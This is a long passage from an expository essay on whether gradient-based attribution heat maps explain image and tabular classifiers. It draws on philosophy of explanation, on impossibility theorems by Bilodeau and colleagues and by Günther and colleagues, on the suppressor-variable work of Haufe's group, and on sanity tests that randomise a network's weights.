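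The dark crown of the junco's head may be like that invitation. Chickadees have a black cap and white cheeks, while a junco's head is dark all over. Imagine a network that computes its logits for the two birds like this:

$$S_{\text{junco}} = 5 + 4d - 3w, \qquad S_{\text{chickadee}} = 3 + 4d + 3w$$

Here $d$ is the darkness of the crown and $w$ the whiteness of the cheek, each from 0 to 1. For a junco with $d = 1$ and $w = 0$, the junco logit is 9 and the chickadee logit is 7. Their gradients are (4, −3) and (4, 3). If the software displays absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did, the two heat maps are identical, with a brightness of 4 on the crown and 3 on the cheek. The crown is brightest on both maps, but it adds the same amount to both logits, so only the cheek can explain why the junco logit is higher.

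In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives a well-known example of two attribution maps for the same photograph of a husky. One map shows a network's evidence that the photograph is of a Siberian husky, and the other shows its evidence that it is of a transverse flute. The maps look nearly the same. One example doesn't establish how often this happens, and Grad-CAM can separate a cat from a dog in one photograph because the animals are in different places. But when two classes depend on the same part of the image, a map that only shows where the evidence is does little to distinguish them.

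A fuller list of causes would not necessarily help. Lipton imagines being given a complete explanation of why his car is belching black smoke. Many of the causes of the smoke also make the car run, so removing one might only disable the engine. He would do better with an explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

Philosophers disagree about whether every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whose work Miller reviews, think people sometimes ask about a plain fact, with no foil, out of curiosity. They expect the answer to such a question to follow an unbroken causal chain. A heat map shows only where that chain begins, so it is not much use for answering these questions.

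Integrated Gradients does have a built-in contrast, because it compares the input with a baseline. With a black baseline, it explains why the junco logit is higher for this photograph than for a black rectangle, which few people would want to know. An engineer could use a photograph of a chickadee as the baseline instead. That would suit what *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) calls a bi-factual question, one about two things that both happened, such as why the network labelled one photograph "junco" and another "chickadee". But the images along the straight line between the two photographs would be blends of both, and the scores would depend on how the network handles those blends.

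### What would have happened otherwise

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, holds that an explanation should let people work out how the outcome would have changed under other conditions. His example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire:

$$E = \frac{\lambda}{2\pi\varepsilon_0 r}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the charge per unit length, $r$ is the distance from the wire and $\varepsilon_0$ is a physical constant. If the charge doubles, so does the field, and the field is half as strong at twice the distance. The same method of derivation works for a wire twisted into a coil. It also shows that copper and iron wires would give the same result.

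The relevant changes are interventions, which alter one factor without disturbing the other causes of the outcome. A barometer falls before a storm, but moving its needle by hand does not cause one, so the reading does not explain the storm.

By this standard a gradient explains something, since it predicts the effect of a small enough intervention on a pixel, but it doesn't reliably predict the effects of larger ones. From the two formulas for the imaginary network, anyone can work out that making the crown pale leaves the label at "junco", and that raising the cheek's whiteness above one third changes it to "chickadee". Neither conclusion follows from the heat map's values of 4 and 3. In a deep network the slopes change as the image does, and some theorems limit what attributions can reveal about larger changes.

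Woodward's paper also sets aside explanations of particular events, which are the kind heat maps are meant to give. It deals with regularities and averages, partly to avoid puzzles about events that had more than one sufficient cause. One such puzzle is a photograph in which a junco's head and tail would each be enough to produce the label.

Attribution scores are also harder to interpret when the inputs represent facts about a person. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey from July 2026, separates attribution from causal effect and calls confusion between them a major source of misinterpretation. An engineer can raise the income figure in a loan application and leave everything else alone, but an applicant who gets a better-paid job will probably also change employer, and perhaps pay off a debt. A correct score for the income figure therefore doesn't predict how the output of the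 bank's model would change if the applicant got that job.

Woodward's requirement also doesn't specify how detailed an explanation should be. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, points out that early versions of the theory give no reason to rate a high-level explanation above a fine-grained physical one. Under those versions, "its cheek is dark" would be no better than 120,000 separate numbers, provided both were equally useful for answering what-if questions. To explain why we prefer the short description, we have to consider the person who receives it.

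### Who is asking

For van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the words alone do not settle which question someone has asked. He represents it by three things:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

$P_k$ is the topic, the fact to be explained. $X$ is the contrast class, which contains the topic and its alternatives. $R$ is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason counts. Someone who asks "Why does the blood circulate?" may want a mechanism (the heart pumps it) or a function (it carries oxygen round the body).

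Van Fraassen judges an answer by setting aside the knowledge that the topic is true and asking how far the answer favours it over the alternatives, given what else the listener accepts. For a heat map, this amounts to covering the label and trying to guess it from the map. If the head is brightest in 90% of the photographs a network labels "junco" and in 90% of those it labels "chickadee", a bright head does not help the viewer choose between them. If the snow is brightest in 60% of the first group and 5% of the second, a map that highlights snow multiplies the odds of "junco" by twelve, so it is a much better answer, although it looks wrong. But the viewer would have to know those percentages already, because a single heat map does not contain them.

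According to Miller, people also rarely want all the causes of an event. They pick one or two, preferring abnormal ones. They tend to ask for explanations when something surprises them. A heat map shows either every score or only the largest ones, but as Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) point out in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, what is relevant to a person depends on that person's interests and expectations as well as on statistical weight.

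The psychologist Hilton (1991) held that a question and its answer should be studied together, and that the answer should be informative and relevant as well as probably true and clear. Suppose an ornithologist and a novice see the same map of the junco photograph. A bright cheek may be informative to the ornithologist, who knows that the cheek distinguishes the two birds, but the novice learns only that the network used the bird's head, which the novice would probably have guessed.

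One part of Miller's review is titled "Causal Attribution is Not Causal Explanation". Social scientists already used "attribution" to mean identifying causes, which they regarded as only one part of explaining. Someone who sees a display of causes still has to construct an explanation from it, and Miller thinks it unreasonable to expect this of lay users for most AI models.

Miller illustrates the alternative with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of spiders, insects and the like. When a person asks why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", the program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. When the person asks how it got eight, the program highlights the legs on the picture. Miller's ideal conversation can therefore include something like a heat map, but it comes after the program has named a property, so the viewer knows what to look for.

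### Understanding as an ability

Peter Lipton's 1990 essay *Contrastive Explanation* treats understanding as "simply more knowledge", namely knowledge of an event and its causes. On this view, anyone who learns from a correct map that the network was sensitive to the bird's head understands the label a little better.

Other philosophers set a harder test. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, argues that understanding a phenomenon means being able to use a theory to predict how it will behave. The theory has to be intelligible to its users, but it need not be true, and idealised or even fictional models are allowed. A review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his criterion as whether scientists can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why*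 (2016), adds abilities such as putting an explanation into one's own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case.

Someone who knows how the imaginary network treats cheeks can do this. A chickadee with its cheeks in deep shadow has $d = 1$ and $w = 0$, the same values as the junco, so the network will classify it as a junco. That person can predict the mistake and might correct it by adding photographs of shaded chickadees to the training data. Someone who has only the heat map knows that the head matters but not which feature of it, and each feature suggests a different prediction about the next bird.

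In practice, this is what Fel means by remarking that attributions reveal where the important parts of an image are but not what the model detected there. Signed gradients are a small exception, because they do show whether a pixel's brightness counts for or against a class.

Fel considered two hypotheses about why the maps helped users so little in complex cases. The first is that attributions do not reveal enough. The second is that vision networks do not reason as people do, in which case the problem is in the model. Fel tested the second by training networks to imitate human explanations as well as to classify images, and their accuracy improved. The two hypotheses call for different remedies. If a network relies on a pattern that people have no word for, naming that pattern is no easier than pointing to it.

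De Regt and Dieks (2003) argue in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that intelligibility depends on context and changes over time. An engineer who has seen a thousand maps from one network may recognise at a glance what a highlighted cheek implies. The theory is about scientists and applies to lay users only by analogy, but it suggests that a map can be intelligible to one viewer and not to another. Experiments are needed to show whether lay users learn to predict a network's behaviour.

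### The critics

Mittelstadt and colleagues compare most explainable AI with scientific modelling. Newtonian mechanics is accurate enough for much everyday engineering, but satellite navigation would be inaccurate without corrections from general relativity. Engineers can use Newton's theory safely because they know roughly where it stops being accurate. An approximation of a neural network is also accurate only within a limited domain, and they argue that it is at best incomprehensible and at worst misleading to a lay user who does not know those limits.

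They are especially critical of the gradient, which they describe as a model fitted to a domain of size 0. They also adapt an example from Miller to show what a single score for each feature leaves out. Someone believes that a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If told that it has three wings, the person will assume that a bee has lost one, but if told that it has two, the person may decide that it is a fly. A single weight for "wings" cannot represent this, because the effect of changing the number of wings depends on both the size of the change and the number of legs. For example, the person will accept that the creature is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings.

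They prefer contrastive explanations that people can discuss and contest. They mention counterfactual explanations, which software can compute exactly, but admit that one alternative case may be irrelevant to what the person wanted to know.

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that changing a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map. He also worried that explanations could deceive. In Mittelstadt and colleagues' summary, an explanation might attribute a decision to an acceptable quality such as "leadership" when that quality is a proxy for a legally protected one. Still, he didn't reject post-hoc explanation altogether. People also explain their decisions afterwards, without access to what happened in their brains, and others often find these explanations useful.

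For high-stakes decisions, where a wrong answer could do serious harm, Rudin wanted engineers to build models that people can read instead of explaining unreadable ones. She argued that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be the model itself, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. This is a strong objection to methods such as LIME, which fit a second model to the first. It applies less directly to the plain gradient, which can give the exact slope at one point and is criticized instead for not telling people what they wanted to know.

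### The defenders

Carlos Zednik, in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021), distinguishes questions about what a system does, why it does it, how it does it and where in the system it happens, and argues that different people need answers to different ones. His "where" refers to places inside the machine, but the general point also applies to places in a photograph. A developer checking for a photographer's watermark needs a location, and for this purpose it hardly matters that a heat map would not meet Woodward's criteria for an explanation. This argument justifies a heat map for a stated question, but *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* argues that researchers have seldom connected their methods to the tasks practitioners have in mind.

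Will Fleisher, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), answers the charge that a simplified explanation is a mere rationalisation. Scientists learn much from models that misrepresent their subjects. The ideal gas law, for example, ignores the volume of the molecules and the forces between them. If post-hoc explanations are also idealised models, they can give real understanding despite being inaccurate. De Regt's theory supports this, since it does not require truth for understanding.

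This does not fully answer Mittelstadt and colleagues. Both sides compare explanations with scientific models, but they differ over whether the user knows an explanation's limits. A chemist knows that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure, but a patient looking at a heat map has no comparable knowledge of its limits, and the display seldom provides it.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that people can learn about the world from an opaque model if there is enough evidence connecting the model with the thing it models. A lack of such evidence limits understanding more than the model's complexity does. If doctors have good independent evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer, a network that classifies moles by appearance can add to their understanding even though nobody can follow its calculations. This kind of understanding depends more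 on ordinary scientific research than on heat maps, and it does little to help a loan applicant who wants to know why the bank's model turned her down.

Andrés Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), only partly agrees with the defenders. He accepts that an explanation can be useful without being strictly true and that its value depends on who is using it. But he thinks people also need a simplified model of the whole system, which a single heat map would not provide, before explanations of single decisions can help them much.

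*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines what four methods assume an explanation to be and places each in a different school of philosophy. The inventors of the plain gradient assumed that a complete explanation exists and can be computed with calculus. Grad-CAM's inventors justified their method by how well it located objects, and LRP's inventors justified theirs by how its pictures looked. Integrated Gradients gives an explanation only relative to a reference point, which Mattioli and colleagues call postmodern. The label seems strained, since Peter Lipton considered comparison with an alternative an ordinary part of explaining. But they are right that small technical changes can alter what a method's results mean, even though all four methods produce similar-looking pictures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends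 that researchers report these assumptions along with the heat map.

### Contrastive gradients

Engineers can meet part of the philosophers' demand by taking the gradient of the difference between two logits:

$$\nabla_x \left(S_{\text{junco}} - S_{\text{chickadee}}\right) = \nabla_x S_{\text{junco}} - \nabla_x S_{\text{chickadee}}$$

The result is one attribution minus the other, with the signs kept. For the imaginary network, this changes the picture considerably:

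| Gradient of | Crown | Cheek |
|---|---|---|
| Junco logit | 4 | −3 |
| Chickadee logit | 4 | 3 |
| Junco logit minus chickadee logit | 0 | −6 |

The crown disappears, since it made no difference, and the negative score for the cheek shows that whitening it would favour the chickadee.

Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig applied the idea to language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022). A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, and an ordinary attribution mixes the evidence for the token's grammar, tense and meaning. If a model continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", we can ask why it did not choose "crying". Both words fit the grammar, so the evidence for a verb ending in "-ing" should largely cancel, leaving the evidence that favours "barking" over "crying", such as the word "dog".

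Contrastive gradients satisfy Peter Lipton's demand better than ordinary ones, and what they select depends on the question. They help less with Woodward's demand, because the scores still describe only very small changes. They also don't identify which property of a region matters. In a real photograph, the bright patch would cover the cheek without showing whether its colour, its texture or its border with the crown was responsible.

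Someone also has to choose the foil. The gradient of a label's log probability chooses one automatically, in a sense. If $a$ is the label and $b$ runs over all the classes, then

$$\nabla_x \log P_a = \sum_b P_b \, \nabla_x (S_a - S_b)$$

This is a sum of contrasts with every other class, each weighted by that class's probability. With logits of 9 for junco, 7 for chickadee and 1 for hammer, the contrast with chickadee gets a weight of about 12% and the contrast with hammer about 0.03%. This weighting is a sensible default, but the second most probable class may not be the alternative the viewer had in mind. Miller suggests asking people for their foil, or inferring it from what they would consider normal.

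The foil may not be one of the network's classes. The standard set of 1,000 classes includes juncos and chickadees but no sparrows, so a network trained on it has no sparrow logit to subtract. Someone who took the bird for a sparrow therefore cannot get a contrastive gradient for that question. Miller's imaginary program gets a similar request when the person asks why it did not label the eight-legged animal an octopus, and it replies that it only classifies arthropods.

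## What mathematical results show

People who see a score for each input often use it to guess what would happen if that input changed. An applicant who sees a positive score beside her income will probably assume that a higher income would have raised the bank's estimate of her. Researchers have proved several theorems about when such guesses are safe. Each depends on assumptions about the model, and some of the conclusions are narrower than they sound.

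### A positive score and a falling output

Suppose a model $f$ has a single input $x$. Its output rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 2$, then falls to 1 at $x = 3$ and keeps falling. To explain the output at $x = 3$ with 0 as the baseline, a method that satisfies completeness must give scores that add up to $f(3) - f(0) = 1$. The only input therefore gets a score of +1, even though raising $x$ from 3 lowers the output.

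The score of +1 is correct, because the output really is 1 higher at $x = 3$ than at the baseline. It just doesn't describe what happens near $x = 3$. Two straight lines make this clearer:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 3 | Score at 3 | Slope at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rises to 2, then falls | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| B: rises in a straight line | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1/3 |
| C: falls in a straight line | 4 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

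Models A and B have the same score but respond to an increase in opposite ways. Models A and C are identical from $x = 2$ onwards, but one scores +1 and the other −3.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this into a general theorem. They imagine a user who wants to decide between two hypotheses about how a model responds when one feature moves a little way from its present value, for instance that the output rises or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and may apply any decision rule to it. The rule's specificity is the probability that it keeps the first hypothesis when that hypothesis is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. Both probabilities are for the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses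 a coin gets 0.5 for each. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, a category that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The two can therefore never add up to more than 1, which is what the coin achieves.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, some of the baseline must lie outside the range of values the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave in either of the hypothesised ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not, and the usual methods give the right answer for them.

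The proof constructs two models that depend only on the feature in question, one rising near the input and the other falling. Completeness and linearity make the feature's score equal to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline. Changing a model far from the input, where the baseline is, can therefore give the score any value. The second model can be changed this way until its score matches the first's, so no decision rule based on the scores can tell the two apart.

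This result shows that the inference is not guaranteed to hold, so a user who knows only that the model is a neural network isn't justified in relying on it. It doesn't show that the scores mislead people about most trained networks, because training may seldom produce the awkward functions used in the proof. A score of 0 also doesn't guarantee that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results, which does not follow.

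### How often the sign is wrong

Bilodeau and colleagues studied how often the failures occur in a simple family of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that the sign of the score at $x = 1$ differs from the sign of the slope there between 25% and 50% of the time.

The case $n = 2$ shows how this happens. Let the baseline be −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The slope at $x = 1$ is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ is above 0.5. The score is

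$$f(1) - \text{average baseline output} = (a - 1) - 0.64a = 0.36a - 1$$

and this is positive only when $a$ is above about 2.8. Whenever $a$ falls between 0.5 and 2.8, the score is negative although the output is rising, and that happens about 31% of the time. The proportion depends heavily on the baseline, however. If the baseline is always 0.8, the score becomes $0.36a - 0.2$, and the sign is wrong only about 2% of the time.

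In the 2022 paper, the researchers also tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. Five were tables of data on wine, credit approval, chess endings, proteins and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and sampled 20 examples. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They used these measurements to determine whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Then they tried to answer the same two questions from the attributions alone.

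SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the researchers counted every pixel as a separate feature, while people look at whole regions of a heat map. A bright patch might still show that a region matters even if the score of a single pixel in it predicts nothing.

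### What does work

The paper also contains positive results. The plain gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in one feature. At $x = 3$ in the example, the gradient is −1, and the output falls as $x$ increases slightly. Complete and linear methods don't guarantee this even for tiny changes, because their scores also depend on the model's behavior at a distant baseline.

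For larger changes, the reliable approach is to change the input and run the model again. Running the example model at $x = 3.1$ corrects the wrong answer suggested by the score of +1. An engineer can test whether a network responds to a watermark by setting the watermark's pixels to random nearby values and checking whether the output changes. This works if the function's steepness is limited, because any sizeable effect then covers a range of values wide enough for random sampling to find. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for a watermark of 10 pixels, about 20,000 runs would have an over 90% chance of detecting an effect of more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

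All this requires access to the model, so a patient with only a printed heat map would need someone else to work out what he wants to ask and run the model for him.

### When one gradient tells you something

The plain gradient succeeds for small enough changes, but the user doesn't know how small a change has to be. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for tables of data in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* The paper was originally titled *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* and was last revised in November 2026.

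Günther and colleagues assume the user already knows what kind of function the model is and its output for one input. Many functions fit that description, and an explanation should rule some of them out. They call an explanation informative if, for a random sample of other inputs, there is some chance that it excludes a pattern of outputs that was possible before. This is a weak requirement, since an explanation meets it even if it only narrows down the model's possible behaviour in a tiny region.

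The gradient still fails if the user knows only that the function is differentiable, meaning that it has a slope everywhere. Given any such function that fits the known output, and any finite list of other inputs, you can reshape the function in a region around the explained input that contains none of the others, so that it has the reported slope at the explained input. The outputs for the listed inputs stay the same, so the explanation doesn't rule out any outputs for them that were possible before.

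A small ripple is enough to cause this. The function

$$f(x) = x + 0.001\sin(5000x)$$

never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, and on any ordinary graph it would look like a straight line. Its gradient is $1 + 5\cos(5000x)$, which swings from 6 to −4 as $x$ moves by about 0.0006. Someone who happened to get the value −4 would conclude that the output falls as $x$ rises, which is wrong for any change large enough to care about.

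The gradient becomes informative if the rate at which it can change is also limited, because the slope at one point must then stay similar nearby. Günther and colleagues found the same pattern with other methods. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees unless their depth is limited. Counterfactual explanations, which several critics of heat maps prefer, can also be uninformative. If a bank's model could be any continuous function, a rejected applicant who learns that another $200 of income would have secured the loan can't safely infer that another $300 would. She learns more if the bank guarantees that $200 is the smallest change that would have worked, because she then knows that $100 would not have been enough.

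These results don't prove that the outputs of trained models fluctuate rapidly with small changes to the input, and some models are probably smooth enough for a gradient to be useful over a reasonable distance. Users can't tell this from a heat map, so Günther and colleagues suggest supplying that information with the explanation. They consider the problem minor for engineers exploring or debugging a model, but serious for people who expect an explanation they can rely on in a legal dispute.

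### Adding the same function to every logit

Even a perfectly smooth model has a problem if the gradient is that of a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. Choose any function $g$ of the image and add it to all of them:

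$$\tilde{S}_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x)$$

The probabilities stay exactly the same, because the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^g\, e^{S_c}}{e^g \sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

But every logit's gradient changes from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$, and since $g$ can be anything, the heat map can be anything too.

The imaginary bird network from the previous section had logits of $5 + 4d - 3w$ for junco and $3 + 4d + 3w$ for chickadee, where $d$ is the darkness of the crown and $w$ the whiteness of the cheek. Subtracting $4d$ from both leaves $5 - 3w$ and $3 + 3w$, and the crown's score drops from 4 to 0. Adding twenty times the brightness of the top left corner to both logits would make that corner the brightest spot on both maps. The network would still give the junco a probability of 88% after either change. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability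 of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made a similar change to a real image network, and the highlighted area in the Grad-CAM maps of its logits moved to the top left corner.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give the natural reply, which is to take the gradient of the probability instead:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

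Adding $g$ to every logit adds $\partial g / \partial x$ to the first term in the brackets. Because the probabilities add up to 1, it adds the same amount to the sum, so the two additions cancel. Contrastive gradients are also unaffected, because subtracting one logit from another removes $g$.

However, gradients of probabilities shrink as the network becomes more certain. With only two classes, the gradient of the junco probability is the contrastive gradient multiplied by $P(1 - P)$. That factor is about 0.1 when the logits are 9 and 7, and about 0.000006 when they are 19 and 7. Lerma and Lucas therefore suggest using logits for Grad-CAM, which suffers from vanishing gradients, and probabilities for methods such as Integrated Gradients, which also collect gradients from points where the network is less certain. But in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation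 of Attributions* (2024), methods of the Grad-CAM type did better with probabilities, and methods that integrate gradients did better with logits.

The algebra proves that logit gradients could be arbitrary, but in ordinary networks they often pick out recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that this happens because the logits also act as an implicit estimate of how common each image is among photographs of its class. The gradient of the junco logit would then show which changes would make the picture a more typical junco photograph, rather than what separates juncos from chickadees. To test this, they trained networks on small photographs in 100 classes. The gradients became more structured when training pushed the implicit estimate closer to the real distribution of images, and less structured when it pushed the estimate the other way. If they are right, a map can look convincing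 for reasons that have little to do with how the network tells classes apart.

### Inputs that only cancel noise

A research group around Stefan Haufe in Berlin has pursued a problem that arises even in a linear model with correct scores. Suppose a bird classifier has two inputs. The brightness of the bird in the photograph, $x_1$, depends on how pale its plumage is, $z$, and on how bright the day was, $e$. The brightness of the snow behind it, $x_2$, depends only on the day:

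$$x_1 = z + e, \qquad x_2 = e$$

The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the plumage exactly. Its gradient is (1, −1), so a heat map of absolute values would show the snow as brightly as the bird. With $z = 1$ and $e = 2$, Integrated Gradients from a black baseline gives the bird 3 and the snow −2. Both methods give the snow a nonzero attribution, although its brightness is unrelated to the species. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable, because it helps a model only by removing noise from another input.

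A viewer could easily conclude from this map that the network has learned to recognise juncos by the snow and needs retraining on other backgrounds. In fact, the network is making a sensible correction for the light.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores when the noise in the two inputs is only partly correlated. The most accurate linear classifier then has weights in the ratio

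$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

where $c$ is the correlation and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of the noise in each input. If the correlation is 0.9 and the noise in $x_1$ is three times as large as in $x_2$, the useless input gets a weight 2.7 times that of the useful one. Looking only at the highest scores therefore doesn't help. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME all gave the suppressor a nonzero score, and counterfactual explanations recommended changing it. So did a common test of faithfulness, which removes inputs and measures how much accuracy drops.

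The methods that gave the suppressor exactly 0 all used statistics from the training data. One of them scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. In the bird example the output is $z$, which is unrelated to the light, so the snow scores 0. The analysis covers only two inputs and a linear model, and Wilming and colleagues expect that real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the target. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) starts from the same example in its work on non-linear models.

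In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised April 2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues give a hospital example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so an accurate model would use age to correct the reading. A doctor who saw a high score for age might reject a good model, or come to believe that age affects the disease. A high score for a protected characteristic such as gender would be just as ambiguous in an audit for discrimination. Haufe and colleagues add that simple, readable models have the same problem, since the bird model's weights are misleading even though anyone can read them. This is a problem for Rudin's proposal to replace explanations with models that people can read.

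Whether the attribution is wrong depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one with a statistical relation to the thing the model predicts, and by that definition the snow's score is a mistake. But if someone edits the photograph to darken only the snow, the model's output does change, and the gradient predicts by how much. If a passing cloud darkens both the snow and the bird, the output stays the same. Attribution scores describe the effect of an edit like this, but a reader who knows nothing about the training data is more likely to be thinking of the cloud. Even a score that describes the model perfectly can therefore mislead that reader about the world.

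### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Correlated inputs also affect lists of the most important features, such as a lender might publish for its credit model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are correlated, no such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model relies more on the first. A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. A complete ranking orders every pair of features without ties; this sense of "complete" is unrelated to scores adding up.

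The proof is four lines long. Income and the debt-to-income ratio are often strongly correlated, so some training runs will produce a model that relies more on income and others a model that relies more on the ratio. Suppose the ranking puts income first. Because the ranking is stable, it puts income first for every model, including those that rely more on the ratio, so it is not faithful to those models. Putting the ratio first fails in the same way, and completeness rules out a tie. The researchers checked the proof by computer.

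The important assumption is that retraining produces some models that rank one feature higher and some that rank the other higher. Caraker and colleagues show that this happens if the features are interchangeable and the training procedure doesn't favour either. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they checked. In their credit example, a lender retrains the same kind of model on the same data 20 times, and SHAP can rank income as the main factor in about half of the models and the debt ratio in the other half. A rejected applicant might be told to work on their income or their debt ratio depending on the random numbers used in training.

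Giving up any one of the properties removes the contradiction. Caraker and colleagues recommend allowing ties. They average the SHAP scores of many separately trained models and report that using 25 or more models brings the rate of reversals below 1%. These averages would suit a lender who wants to know which features matter for this kind of model in general. They are less suitable for the applicant, because the particular model that turned her down may have relied mostly on her income.

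The theorem concerns overall rankings across retrained models, so it does not show that a heat map of one photograph is wrong about the network that produced it. It also differs from the result of Bilodeau and colleagues, which Caraker and colleagues wrongly summarise as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, since Integrated Gradients has both.

### Starting again from simpler functions

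If completeness causes so much trouble, one response is to drop it. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that if a method satisfies completeness and linearity, and gives a score of 0 to inputs the model ignores, then for a smooth model its scores equal

$$\nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \text{a remainder}$$

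where $x'$ is the baseline, $x_0$ is any chosen point and $\odot$ means multiplying input by input. With a black baseline and $x_0 = x$, the main term is simply gradient times input. For methods whose scores change only a little when the model does, the remainder has a limit proportional to the model's greatest curvature, so for nearly linear models all these methods give nearly the same scores. For sharply bent functions the limit is too loose to mean much. The head-and-tail function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ has a corner where the curvature is infinite, and gradient times input and Integrated Gradients disagree about it at (1, 1).

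Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity and build upwards. They begin with functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and decide what scores those should have. Any continuous function is close to a sum of many such boxes of different heights, so linearity extends the scores to the whole model, provided that small changes to the model cause only small changes in its scores. In their simplest version with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, the result is

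$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy, \qquad \phi_2 = \int_0^1 f(y, x_2)\,dy$$

Each score is the average output when one input keeps its value and the other varies from 0 to 1. For the junco photograph at (1, 1), the head and the tail each score 1, because either is enough for the full output. This is arguably a better description than the 0 or 0.5 that the other methods give. The scores add up to 2 although the output is 1, which is possible because the method gives up completeness.

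But a photograph that shows almost nothing of either part would give each a score of about 0.5, because the average includes cases where the other part is visible. A lay user would find it hard to see why a hidden head should score 0.5. Changing the boxes changes the scores, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau recover several existing methods by varying the boxes. The user therefore has to choose how to weight the possible inputs, much as users of Integrated Gradients have to choose a baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau offer a way to check whether a choice is good, but it requires knowing in advance which features the model uses.

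## Tests on networks without human subjects

To check an attribution directly, researchers would need to know which features the model uses, and for a deep network nobody knows that. They have therefore tested the methods indirectly. Some damage the network and see whether the attribution map changes, or damage the picture and see whether the network's output changes. Others plant a feature that the network has to use and see whether the map highlights it.

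### Scrambling the weights

A map that explains a trained network should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the layer that outputs the logits towards the pixels. For the junco photograph they replaced the weights in 17 stages and drew a new map after each. In a second test, on small images of digits and clothes, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

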